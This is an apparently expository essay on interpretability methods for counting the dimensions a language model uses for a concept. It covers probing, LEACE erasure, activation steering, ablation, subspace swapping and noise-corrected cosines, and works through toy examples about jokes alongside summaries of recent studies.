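The best linear probe weights each number by the gap between its class averages divided by its variance. This gives weights of 2/1 and 2/9, or $(9, 1)$ after rescaling. The score $9h_1 + h_2$ averages 10 for jokes and −10 for other sentences. Its variance is $81 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 90$, so the standard deviation is about 9.5. The cut-off at zero is 1.05 standard deviations from each average, so the probe classifies about 85% of sentences correctly.

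Now we project out $(9, 1)$. Only the position along the perpendicular direction, $(1, -9)$, remains. The score $h_1 - 9h_2$ averages −8 for jokes and 8 for other sentences, with a standard deviation of 27, so a second probe still classifies about 62% of sentences correctly. The iteration stops only after we remove this direction too, which leaves nothing, so it counts two dimensions.

If we instead remove the mean difference, $(1, 1)$, only the position along $(1, -1)$ remains. The score $h_1 - h_2$ follows the same bell curve, centred on 0, for both kinds, so removing one dimension is enough to prevent any probe, linear or not, from doing better than 50%.

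The difference arises because the probe gives little weight to the noisy second number, even though jokes differ from other sentences as much in that number as in the first. Projecting out the probe's weights therefore leaves 62% of the length of the mean difference. The mean difference is the right direction to remove, although it is less accurate as a probe, at about 74%.

### Why removing the mean difference is enough

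*LEACE* (2023) proves the general rule behind the example. If every class has the same average hidden state, no linear probe does better than one that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same score. The rule holds for every convex loss. A loss is the penalty that training reduces, and it is convex if the penalty for an average of several scores is never larger than the average of their penalties. Convex losses include the ones usually used to train linear probes, such as cross-entropy (the loss in logistic regression) and squared error.

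The proof for a yes/no label is short. Let $z$ be the label, $\mu$ the average hidden state that both classes share, $s = w \cdot h + b$ the score of any linear probe, and $L(s, z)$ a convex loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(s, z)] = \sum_z P(z)\, \mathbb{E}[L(s, z) \mid z] \;\ge\; \sum_z P(z)\, L\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z],\, z\big) = \sum_z P(z)\, L(w \cdot \mu + b,\, z).$$

The first step splits the expected loss by class. The inequality is Jensen's inequality, which applies within each class because the loss is convex in the score. The last step holds because the probe is linear, so the average score in a class is the score of that class's average hidden state, which is $w \cdot \mu + b$ for both classes. The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that always gives the score $w \cdot \mu + b$, so for every linear probe, some constant score does at least as well.

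Removing the mean difference always makes the class averages equal. If the averages are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and a projection $P$ sends $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ to zero, then $P\mu_1 = P\mu_0$. *LEACE* also proves that if no linear probe beats a constant under cross-entropy, the class averages must be equal. So the erasure dimension of a yes/no label is 1 if the averages differ and 0 if they do not, regardless of the model's architecture or training.

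For $m$ classes, a researcher has to remove every direction in which the class averages differ. These directions span at most $m-1$ dimensions. If the averages lie in a plane, as they would if weekdays formed a perfect circle, removing two dimensions is enough in theory. In practice, sampling error shifts each estimated average slightly, so the estimates almost always span the full $m-1$. Exact removal would therefore take 44 dimensions for the 45 part-of-speech tags, although ten or fewer are enough to predict most tags. Prediction needs fewer dimensions because it allows some error, while exact removal has to eliminate even small differences between the averages.

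Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a probe can classify well even when its average score is the same for both classes. Suppose that 90% of jokes score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of non-jokes score −1 and the rest score 9. Both averages are 0, yet a cut-off at zero classifies 90% of sentences correctly. Logistic regression would not find this cut-off, because the few extreme scores would add too much to its loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A linear score can have equal class averages and still rank examples better than chance. Studies that report removal should therefore name the loss used to train the probes and the measure used to evaluate them.

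### How LEACE removes one direction

Many projections make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance that they move. It subtracts the overall average, rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance (this is called whitening), projects out the direction that is correlated with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, these steps reduce to

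$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the mean difference, $\mu$ is now the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, here assumed to be invertible. LEACE moves every hidden state along the mean difference, by an amount that depends on the score along $w$.

In the two-number example, $w$ is $(9, 1)$, the direction of the best probe. In LEACE, $w$ determines how far each state moves, and the mean difference determines the direction it moves in. The average squared movement is 3.8, compared with 7 for the ordinary projection, which deletes the part along $(1, 1)$. Both methods remove one dimension and leave a state that depends only on $h_1 - h_2$. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the two methods coincide when the hidden states average zero and have the same variance in all directions.

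Each extra round of iterated projection also removes a dimension that may have nothing to do with the label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single projection of the mean difference with 35 rounds of iterated projection for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well. The extra rounds seemed to reduce subtler traces of gender bias, but the researchers got similar reductions by removing random directions after the mean difference or after the first eight rounds. They concluded that these further reductions came from having fewer dimensions overall. The use of 35 rounds is therefore not evidence that gender took up 35 dimensions.

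The same reasoning applies to Shah and colleagues' harmfulness probes. After they removed the first probes' weights, a second round of probes still worked. This is expected when the best probe and the mean difference point in different directions, so it does not show that harmfulness needs a second dimension. If they had removed the mean difference instead, linear probes could not have detected harmfulness, at least on the examples used to compute that difference.

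### More dimensions than examples

All of this assumes that a probe's accuracy reflects the hidden states and not the probe's own flexibility. That assumption fails when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. To give $n$ hidden states arbitrary scores, we solve $n$ equations of the form $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$, where the unknowns are the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$. If $n$ is at most $d + 1$ and the hidden states are not in some special position, a solution exists for every choice of scores. In a plane, for instance, a straight line can separate three points under any labelling, unless the points lie on a line. A thousand puns and a thousand rewordings in 4,096 dimensions give 2,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns, so a probe can fit them perfectly even if the labels are random.

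Gao and colleagues found that perfect fits are common in practice. They trained linear classifiers with very weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on six datasets at each of 28 layers, and 152 of the 168 classifiers made no errors on their training examples. For hate speech, this happened in 26 of 28 layers, although hate speech probes reached only 74% to 79% on new examples at the best layer of each model the team studied. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a probe has captured a property. The experiment used the true labels, so it did not test whether random labels would fit as well.

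A probe that has merely fitted random labels can be identified by its accuracy of about 50% on held-out examples. But a probe may score well on those examples by relying on something they share with the training examples. For instance, if a pun is in the training set and its rewording or another pun from the same template is in the test set, the probe may succeed by detecting the template. Keeping related examples in the same set reduces this risk. Gao and colleagues did this for a dataset of factual statements by grouping the statements about each subject. Their linear probe's advantage over a non-linear competitor fell from 1.94 points with random splits to 0.01 with grouped splits. Accuracy did not fall, so in this case the split affected the comparison of methods more than the level of performance.

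A stricter check is to test a probe on data from a different source than its training data. Wang and colleagues trained their grammaticality probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had written or people had judged. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own sentence probabilities did. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English reached an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish, compared with 0.66 for the probabilities. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, the probe was worse than the probabilities at identifying the plausible one, which suggests that it had not simply learned to detect odd sentences.

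Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019. For part of speech, the control gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. The hidden states have no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hernandez and Andreas ran their search for the smallest $k$ on such controls too. These are their results for BERT's eighth layer, with the non-linear probe:

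| Task | Accuracy, real labels | Dimensions | Accuracy, random labels | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88% | 7 | 75% | 256 |
| Grammatical relation | 90% | 5 | 25% | 64 |
| Word it depends on | 81% | 13 | 71% | 12 |

For part of speech, the probe got 75% of the meaningless tags right, which would be worrying on its own, but it needed 256 dimensions to do so and only seven for the real tags. This contrast is better evidence of a compact representation than the seven alone. For the third task, the probe needed about as few dimensions for the control labels as for the real ones. A control is only useful if it is about as hard to memorise as the real task, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this one was too easy because it has only three distinct labels.

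They also probed a BERT with random weights. At its first layer, the part-of-speech probe needed 14 dimensions and reached 72% accuracy, compared with five dimensions and 84% after training. Much of the accuracy was therefore available before training, presumably because many words nearly always have the same tag.

In a control for humour, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs, such as joke templates or topics. If every sentence occurs once and gets its own random label, a probe can't memorise anything that helps on new sentences, so it will score about 50% on them. A researcher could label half the templates "positive" at random and measure how well a probe predicts those labels for new jokes from the same templates.

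Small samples affect removal as well. As He and colleagues note, LEACE's guarantee holds for the examples used to estimate the averages, but not necessarily for others. On those examples, every newly trained linear probe is guaranteed to fail, so testing on them is useless. On new examples, some of the true mean difference survives because the estimate points in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose the estimation error is perpendicular to the true difference. If its squared length is 1% of the true difference's squared length, 10% of the true difference's length remains after the projection. If the two squared lengths are equal, 71% remains. A new probe may find this remainder, and a researcher could mistake sampling error for a second dimension of the concept.

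### What linear removal leaves behind

Two classes can have equal averages and still differ in a way that a non-linear probe can detect. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is 1 for formal wording and −1 for informal wording, that another is 1 for a serious topic and −1 for a silly one, and that a sentence is funny when the two clash, as in a formal speech about a sandwich. If all four combinations are equally common, funny and unfunny sentences both average $(0, 0)$, so there is nothing for a linear probe to find and the erasure dimension is 0. A non-linear probe that multiplies the two numbers can still identify every funny sentence.

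*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends iterated removal to such cases. It trains a non-linear classifier and uses the classifier's gradient to project the property out of each vector. It then repeats these steps, because more than one curved surface may separate the classes. The gradient of a non-linear classifier can point in a different direction for every vector, so the number of rounds does not measure the number of dimensions here either.

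Linear probes can also succeed within a subgroup after failing on the data as a whole. Let the first number in a hidden state be 1 for jokes and 0 otherwise, and the second 1 for informal wording and 0 for formal. Let 80% of jokes and 20% of other sentences be informal. The class averages are $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.2)$, so the mean difference is $(1, 0.6)$. After we project it out, only the score $0.6h_1 - h_2$ remains:

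| | Jokes | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | −0.4 | −1 |
| Formal | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires. But a cut-off at −0.7 perfectly separates jokes from non-jokes among informal sentences, and a cut-off at 0.3 does the same among formal ones. The procedure removed a mixture of humour and informality because the two were correlated in the data.

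He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever two yes/no labels are associated. Any removal that blocks linear probes for one label, both overall and within each value of the other label, also destroys the linear signal for that other label. In their tests on image models, linear or non-linear classifiers could still detect the erased attribute within groups after LEACE, for all four models they tried on photographs of faces. In chest X-rays, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

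Their alternative makes the averages equal within each group. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, while allowing only a small difference in how detectable the tube remained. In the table's example, this means removing $(1, 0)$, the direction in which jokes differ from other sentences of the same register. One dimension is again enough because that direction is the same in formal and informal text. If it differed between the two, a researcher would have to remove two dimensions, and with ten groups, up to ten. Unlike the erasure dimension for the whole dataset, the number of dimensions to remove here can vary from model to model, because it depends on whether jokes change the hidden state in the same way across settings.

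## How many dimensions change the model's behaviour

The probe dimension and the erasure dimension describe what a classifier can find in the hidden states. The intervention dimension is the smallest number of dimensions a researcher must change to get most of the effect that changing all of them would have on the model's output. It can exceed 1 even for a yes/no property, so we can learn more about a model from it than from the other two. But it depends heavily on the experimental setup, and some published subspace sizes look like intervention dimensions but measure something else.

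### Measuring the intervention dimension

Suppose we have a thousand puns and their literal rewordings. We show a model one sentence at a time, ask whether it is a joke, and record the log-odds of "yes" over "no" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). Say the literal sentences average −2. We then rerun the model on each literal sentence, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one from the matching pun. If the average rises to 1, the whole-state effect is 3.

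Next we choose a $k$-dimensional subspace, the same one for all pairs, and replace only the part of the hidden state that lies in it. The share of the effect recovered is

$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{m_k - m_0}{m_{\text{full}} - m_0},$$

where $m_0$ is the average log-odds without any change, $m_k$ the average after changing $k$ dimensions, and $m_{\text{full}}$ the average after changing the whole state. We raise $k$ until the share stops growing much. With invented numbers:

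| Dimensions changed | Log-odds of "yes" | Share of whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 92% |
| All | 1 | 100% |

The curve flattens at four dimensions, so the intervention dimension is about 4 for this layer, token and question. Four is an upper bound, because a better search might find three dimensions that work as well.

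Two experimental set-ups give a count of one dimension for any model. The first uses a new subspace for each pair of a pun and its rewording. The two hidden states differ along a single direction, so swapping along it replaces the whole difference. The second measures a score that the model computes linearly from the hidden state, so swapping along the score's weight vector recovers the full effect. The difference between two token scores is nearly a linear function of the hidden state after the last layer. The count is informative only if the subspace is the same for many inputs and there are non-linear layers between the change and the output.

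Random subspaces of the same size serve as a baseline. If the rest of the model were linear, swapping $k$ random dimensions out of $d$ would recover $k/d$ of the effect on average, which is 0.1% for four dimensions out of 4,096. Almost any subspace computed from the data will recover more, because it contains more of the difference between the two states. A stricter baseline uses the first $k$ principal components, or random directions scaled to disturb the model as much as the tested subspace does.

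### Steering, ablation and swapping

Steering tests whether a change to a model's activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Even if adding a direction makes the model joke, the model may produce jokes by other means when nobody intervenes.

Adding one fixed vector changes one dimension, however many dimensions went into computing that vector. A good example is contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, designed to remove irrelevant features such as topic from a steering vector. The method compares a target concept with several others. It first subtracts the grand mean $\mu_G$, which is the average of all the concepts' means, from every hidden state. Then it computes

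$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{other}}, \qquad v = P_k(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_G).$$

The matrix $S$ of a concept records how far its examples lie from the grand mean in each direction, and $\bar{S}_{\text{other}}$ is the average of these matrices over the other concepts. The eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the target's examples lie far from the grand mean and the other concepts' examples do not. $P_k$ projects onto the first $k$ of these eigenvectors, and $r$ sets how strongly the method avoids directions shared with the other concepts. The subspace has $k$ dimensions, but the method adds only one vector, $v$.

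The filter worked well when the training data were deliberately biased. For ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic. The bias reduced the steering score of the unfiltered vector from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the filtered vector still scored 0.543. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.849 without the filter and 0.071 with it.

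The best value of $k$, however, describes how strict a filter worked best, not the size of a concept. For agreeableness, tuning selected 2 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, 1 in Qwen3-8B and 32 in Gemma-2-9B. Using 32 dimensions for every concept still beat all the competing steering methods in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information in a subspace. It can miss a subspace that the model uses. If two directions both carry the information that a sentence is a joke, and later layers can use either, deleting one will not change the model's behaviour. Ablation can also exaggerate a subspace's importance, because other properties may overlap with the deleted directions, and because setting the hidden state's coordinates in the subspace to zero may produce a hidden state that no ordinary text produces. Replacing the coordinates with their averages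 over many texts reduces this last problem.

Swapping a subspace between two inputs uses only positions that occurred in real texts:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{literal}} + P(h_{\text{pun}} - h_{\text{literal}}),$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. In the earlier three-number example, swapping along the mean difference, (2, 0, 1), turns the literal ball sentence's (1, 2, 1) into (3, 2, 2), which matches the pun's (3, 1, 2) except in the second number. If the model now treats the literal sentence as a joke, the subspace is sufficient to transfer the behaviour. To test necessity, we swap everything except the subspace, which gives (1, 1, 1), and check whether the model still treats the sentence as literal.

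Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the right subspace by training. It starts with $k$ perpendicular directions and swaps the model's activations along them between many pairs of inputs. After each swap, it compares the model's output with the output that should result if only the chosen property had changed. For example, moving humour from a pun about a boat into a literal sentence about a ball should change the answer to "Is this a joke?" but not to "What is it about?" Gradient descent then turns the directions to reduce the error, while the model's weights stay fixed. Repeating the search for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on gives a curve like the one in the table, and testing on new pairs shows whether the subspace works beyond the training examples.

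### Layers, token positions and contexts

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how many directions affect the next-token probabilities. For each text and layer, they measured how strongly the output reacts to a small push in every direction, and took the participation ratio of these sensitivities. The median was 23 to 47 directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. A small push in most directions therefore has little effect. These numbers cover the model's output as a whole, so they don't show how many dimensions the model uses for any one concept.

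The effect of a push on one concept also depends on the context. Shafran and Geva represented each of 50 concepts by a set of words, and calculated how a small push along a direction $v$ changes the total probability of those words:

$$\text{change} \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Here $p$ is the model's next-token distribution, $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, and $Jv$ is how much the push raises each token's score. The three factors are two standard deviations and a correlation, all weighted by $p$. The first is large if the push affects the output at all. The second equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's words, so it is about 16 times smaller when $q$ is 0.1% than when $q$ is 50%. The correlation is high if the push raises the scores of the concept's words more than those of other words, and negative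 if it lowers them.

The researchers then steered along mean differences in 16,000 web texts. The effect was 84% smaller when only the first factor was low, and 95% smaller when only the second was low, than when all three were high. When only the third factor, the correlation, was low, steering could make the concept's words less likely.

Token position matters for the same reason. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the output is over three times as sensitive to changes at the last token as at earlier ones. But pushing towards "green" has a 3.2 times larger effect on the answer at the earlier word "green" than at the last token, because the correlation is 0.88 at the earlier word and only 0.14 at the last token. An intervention dimension measured at the last token could therefore be quite different from one measured a few words earlier.

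Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that best promotes a concept in each context. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction from another context achieved at most 40% of the correlation achieved by the context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. One direction may therefore be enough for each text, while a subspace that works optimally for a hundred texts needs many more. The result may exaggerate the differences between contexts, because the calculation maximises correlation regardless of how much the output changes, so it can select directions with weak effects that happen to work for one text. A single mean difference does steer many texts, even if it is not the best direction for any of them.

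### When a strong push damages the text

If steering has little effect, a researcher can increase its strength, but only up to a point. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%. Steering strongly enough to promote other tokens generally also made the text less fluent. This was true of both random and concept directions, so the limit depends mostly on the context rather than the direction chosen.

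Damaged text can still score well if a judge checks only whether it expresses the concept. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations. With ordinary mean-difference steering, the share of replies that expressed the concept was 51% at the start and 50% at the end. But the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%, largely because the model had begun to repeat itself, and only 10% of the final replies were fluent and also expressed the concept.

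Xenos and colleagues guarded against this in their tests on personality and emotion by counting a steering result only if fluency and relevance to the prompt both stayed above 85%. They also set the steering strength as a fraction of each hidden state's length, since the same absolute strength can be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another. Directions can also be compared at strengths that have equal side effects on unrelated text, which matters most when the directions come from different methods.

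### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made such a comparison with a family of directions that runs from an accurate probe to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class, and $\delta$ is the mean difference. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, as a good probe does. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. The researchers tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference on truthfulness and sentiment, in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions, they set the strength of each so that all of them changed the models' predictions on 200 neutral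 sentences by the same amount.

The best probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, they found that in 59 of 60 cases the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe was. That count includes cases where the two directions were the same.

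The two-number example from the previous section suggests an explanation. The mean difference pointed along (1, 1) and the best probe's weights were (9, 1), so the cosine between them was 0.78. If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along (1, 1), then steering along the probe's weights has 78% of the effect of steering equally far along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used this assumption to correctly predict where along the family steering would work best for both concepts in all three models.

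Sentiment looked like an exception when the texts used to compute the directions differed from those used for steering. In that case, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. When the texts matched, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

In the same study, the researchers steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share it declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions with an equal side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing answers that were already unstable, but most of it depends on the direction.

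A single dimension can thus be enough for probing a concept, and a different one enough for steering it. Two findings that the concept is one-dimensional do not confirm each other unless the directions are also similar.

### Restricting probes to directions that affect the output

A probe's direction steers poorly if much of it lies in dimensions that barely affect the model's output. Shafran and Geva tried to correct this by restricting probes to the directions that affect the output most. For each concept and layer, they averaged the output's sensitivity over many texts, kept the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 directions, and trained a linear probe in the subspace they span.

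Restricting the probes to 128 directions raised the median steering score by 118% for Gemma-2-9B, 57% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The score combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, and most of the gain came from clearer expression. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, so the method mainly fixed a weakness of probes rather than producing a better kind of steering.

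Every restricted probe is still a single direction, and the subspace only limits where that direction can point, so 128 is not the number of dimensions a concept takes up. The small loss in accuracy also doesn't prove that concepts are concentrated in sensitive directions, since a probe may do well in almost any 128-dimensional subspace. Training probes in random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the 90.4% is due to selecting sensitive directions.

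### A readable error that steering did not correct

A direction that has some effect on the output may not produce the desired change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Liu calls such an error overthinking if at least six of ten sampled attempts at the question are correct.

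A linear probe was not very good at telling overthinking from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class, and it detected only about a third of the overthinking errors. A second probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, varying the method (including mean differences and probe weights), the number of layers, the strength and the number of dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a separate subspace for each type of error had almost no effect, whether the subspace had one, three or five dimensions. Steering along the direction that different types of error shared reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The same code could steer refusal, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

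In three set-ups that Liu examined more closely, the interventions changed 38% to 56% of the model's answers, but about as many answers, or more, became wrong as became right. The interventions would have counted as very successful if the experiments had measured only whether answers changed.

Removing the overthinking direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions one at a time raised it by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This suggests that the model also uses the overthinking direction to answer correctly, but a difference of about two standard deviations from only ten random directions is not strong evidence. Liu found that 88% of the direction was shared with a general direction for correct and incorrect answers, so steering the model along it to fix one kind of error would disturb answers in general.

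The failure applies to fixed, low-rank linear changes. A small non-linear network that Liu trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and distributed alignment search has not been tested on this problem. Liu calculates that 29 results near zero would be extremely unlikely if steering added 2.5 points, but the set-ups shared questions and used related directions, so the results are not independent. The probe for overthinking was also weak, which makes this a hard test for steering. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a similar failure with a stronger signal. A probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning predicted whether its answer to a logic question would be correct, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.758, but steering along probe-derived directions did not improve the answers.

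### Better probes and weaker ablations

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (*H-Probes*, 2026) found that improving a probe can reduce the effect of removing what it found. They asked models to find the shortest path between points in small binary trees, where every point above the bottom level branches into two. They then looked for the tree's structure in the hidden states of the points named in the answer.

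Dawes and colleagues first reduced the hidden states to 10 principal components. Within these, they trained a projection to five dimensions in which the distance between two points' hidden states matches the number of steps between the points in the tree. A separate linear regression gave a direction for depth, the number of steps from the top. They then deleted all six dimensions at layer 31 of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and reran it on problems it had solved.

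Deleting the first six principal components of the model's reasoning text reduced accuracy by about as much. Deleting the first six components of the tree points' own hidden states reduced it somewhat more, and deleting the entire hidden state reduced it to zero. In a follow-up with school mathematics problems, deleting the five distance dimensions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. A chat model's accuracy fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a random subspace.

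When the researchers kept 50 principal components instead of 10, the probes predicted the tree structure much better, but deleting their dimensions changed the model's output scores far less. The researchers deleted six dimensions in both cases, but with 50 components the probe could also use directions with less variance, where even a small difference is easy to detect.

Dawes and colleagues conclude that the additional directions matter less to the model, and they use 10 components for their main results. However, the amount of variance deleted could also explain the effect. The first 10 components hold about 90% of the variance in most layers, so six dimensions chosen from them will usually contain a large part of it, and deleting that much may harm the model whether or not it concerns trees. The strong effect of deleting ordinary principal components is consistent with this. Deleting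 random six-dimensional subspaces of the same 10 components would be a better control than deleting random subspaces of the whole space. Until someone runs that control, six is a reasonable estimate of how many dimensions the probes used, but it is less certain that the model needs six.

### Subspaces that work through an unused pathway

Distributed alignment search avoids the gap between probing and steering because it selects directions by their effect on the output. But Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that it can select a subspace which, when swapped, changes the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

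In a small example, close to one of theirs, the hidden state has three numbers. The first is 1 for jokes and −1 for other sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence. The third has the same values as the first. The model's joke score is twice the second number plus the third, so for ordinary sentences it equals the third.

| Change to the literal sentence | Hidden state | Joke score |
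|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Swap the whole state with a pun's | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0) recovers 100% of the effect, although this direction leaves out the only number that the model normally uses. Jokes differ from other sentences in the first number. Because the direction ties the first two numbers together, the swap also changes the second number, which affects the score. The test for necessity does not reveal the problem either. Swapping everything except this direction gives (0, −1, 1) and a score of −1, which makes the direction look necessary.

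Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later layers ignore. In this example, that leaves (0, 1, 0), and swapping along it changes nothing because the second number is 0 in both sentences. They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Swapping along a direction inside one feed-forward layer changed the answer, but most of this effect disappeared after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. They do not reject subspace swapping in general. On the same task, they also used the method to find a direction that agreed with earlier, detailed work on how the model solves it.

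In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because sensible explanations can also meet it. For example, a model might add two numbers, one that is 1 for jokes and −1 for other sentences, and another that is its exact opposite. The first number is a joke signal that the model uses, even though the second cancels it. But the sum does not change along the direction (1, −1), in which jokes and other sentences differ. It changes only along (1, 1), in which they never differ. Swapping the first number alone therefore works in the same way as the supposed illusion and fails the same test. They also attribute the cases found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

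The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how a model normally recognises a joke, but less so for someone who only wants to control its output. In the three-number example, both swaps change the score and give an intervention dimension of 1, but only the swap along (0, 0, 1) identifies the number that the model uses when nobody intervenes.

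## One concept with several dimensions, or several concepts

Suppose a researcher computes mean differences for puns, satire and slapstick, each against its own set of similar but unfunny texts, and finds that the three vectors have a rank of 3 at a 95% threshold. Humour may be one concept that the model represents in three dimensions. The model may also represent three separate things that English groups under one word. Or all three vectors may be noisy estimates of the same direction. The rank is 3 in every case, so the researcher needs other tests to tell these possibilities apart.

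### Correcting cosines for noise

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. We estimate each direction twice, from two separate sets of examples, and take the cosine of the two results. This cosine is the direction's reliability. If each estimate is the true vector $t$ plus a random error $e$ that is perpendicular to everything else, the reliability is

$$r = \frac{|t|^2}{|t|^2 + |e|^2}.$$

The same errors reduce the cosine between two different concepts. They lengthen both vectors without adding anything to their dot product, so

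$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

If the directions for two concepts have a true cosine of 0.9 and each has a reliability of 0.6, the measured cosine is about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A researcher who saw only 0.54 might conclude that the two concepts are merely related. Dividing the measured cosine by 0.6 recovers the true value of 0.9.

Noise alone can explain the rank of 3, as with the 55 identical subconcepts earlier. With one true direction and reliabilities of 0.6, every pair of estimates has a cosine of about 0.6, and two singular directions account for only 87% of the total squared length. Correcting for the noise brings every cosine to 1 and the rank to 1.

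Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applies the same correction to the agreement between two models' tables of cosines. Two of the study's warnings also apply here. Dividing by a low reliability magnifies any remaining noise, and a corrected value above 1 means the assumptions have failed. The main assumption is that the errors are independent, which is false if two concepts share negative examples. The correction also can't remove a consistent bias, such as the dataset differences that may have affected the harmfulness probes.

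### Features that cannot be split

If the three dimensions survive the correction, they may still be a bundle of simpler properties. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that separates a bundle from a single multi-dimensional feature. They treat a feature as a function that assigns each text in some set a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that its coordinates divide into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

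- The two groups are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The points fall into two sets that do not overlap, and $b$ is zero throughout one of them. This happens when two properties never occur together.

If no choice of axes achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

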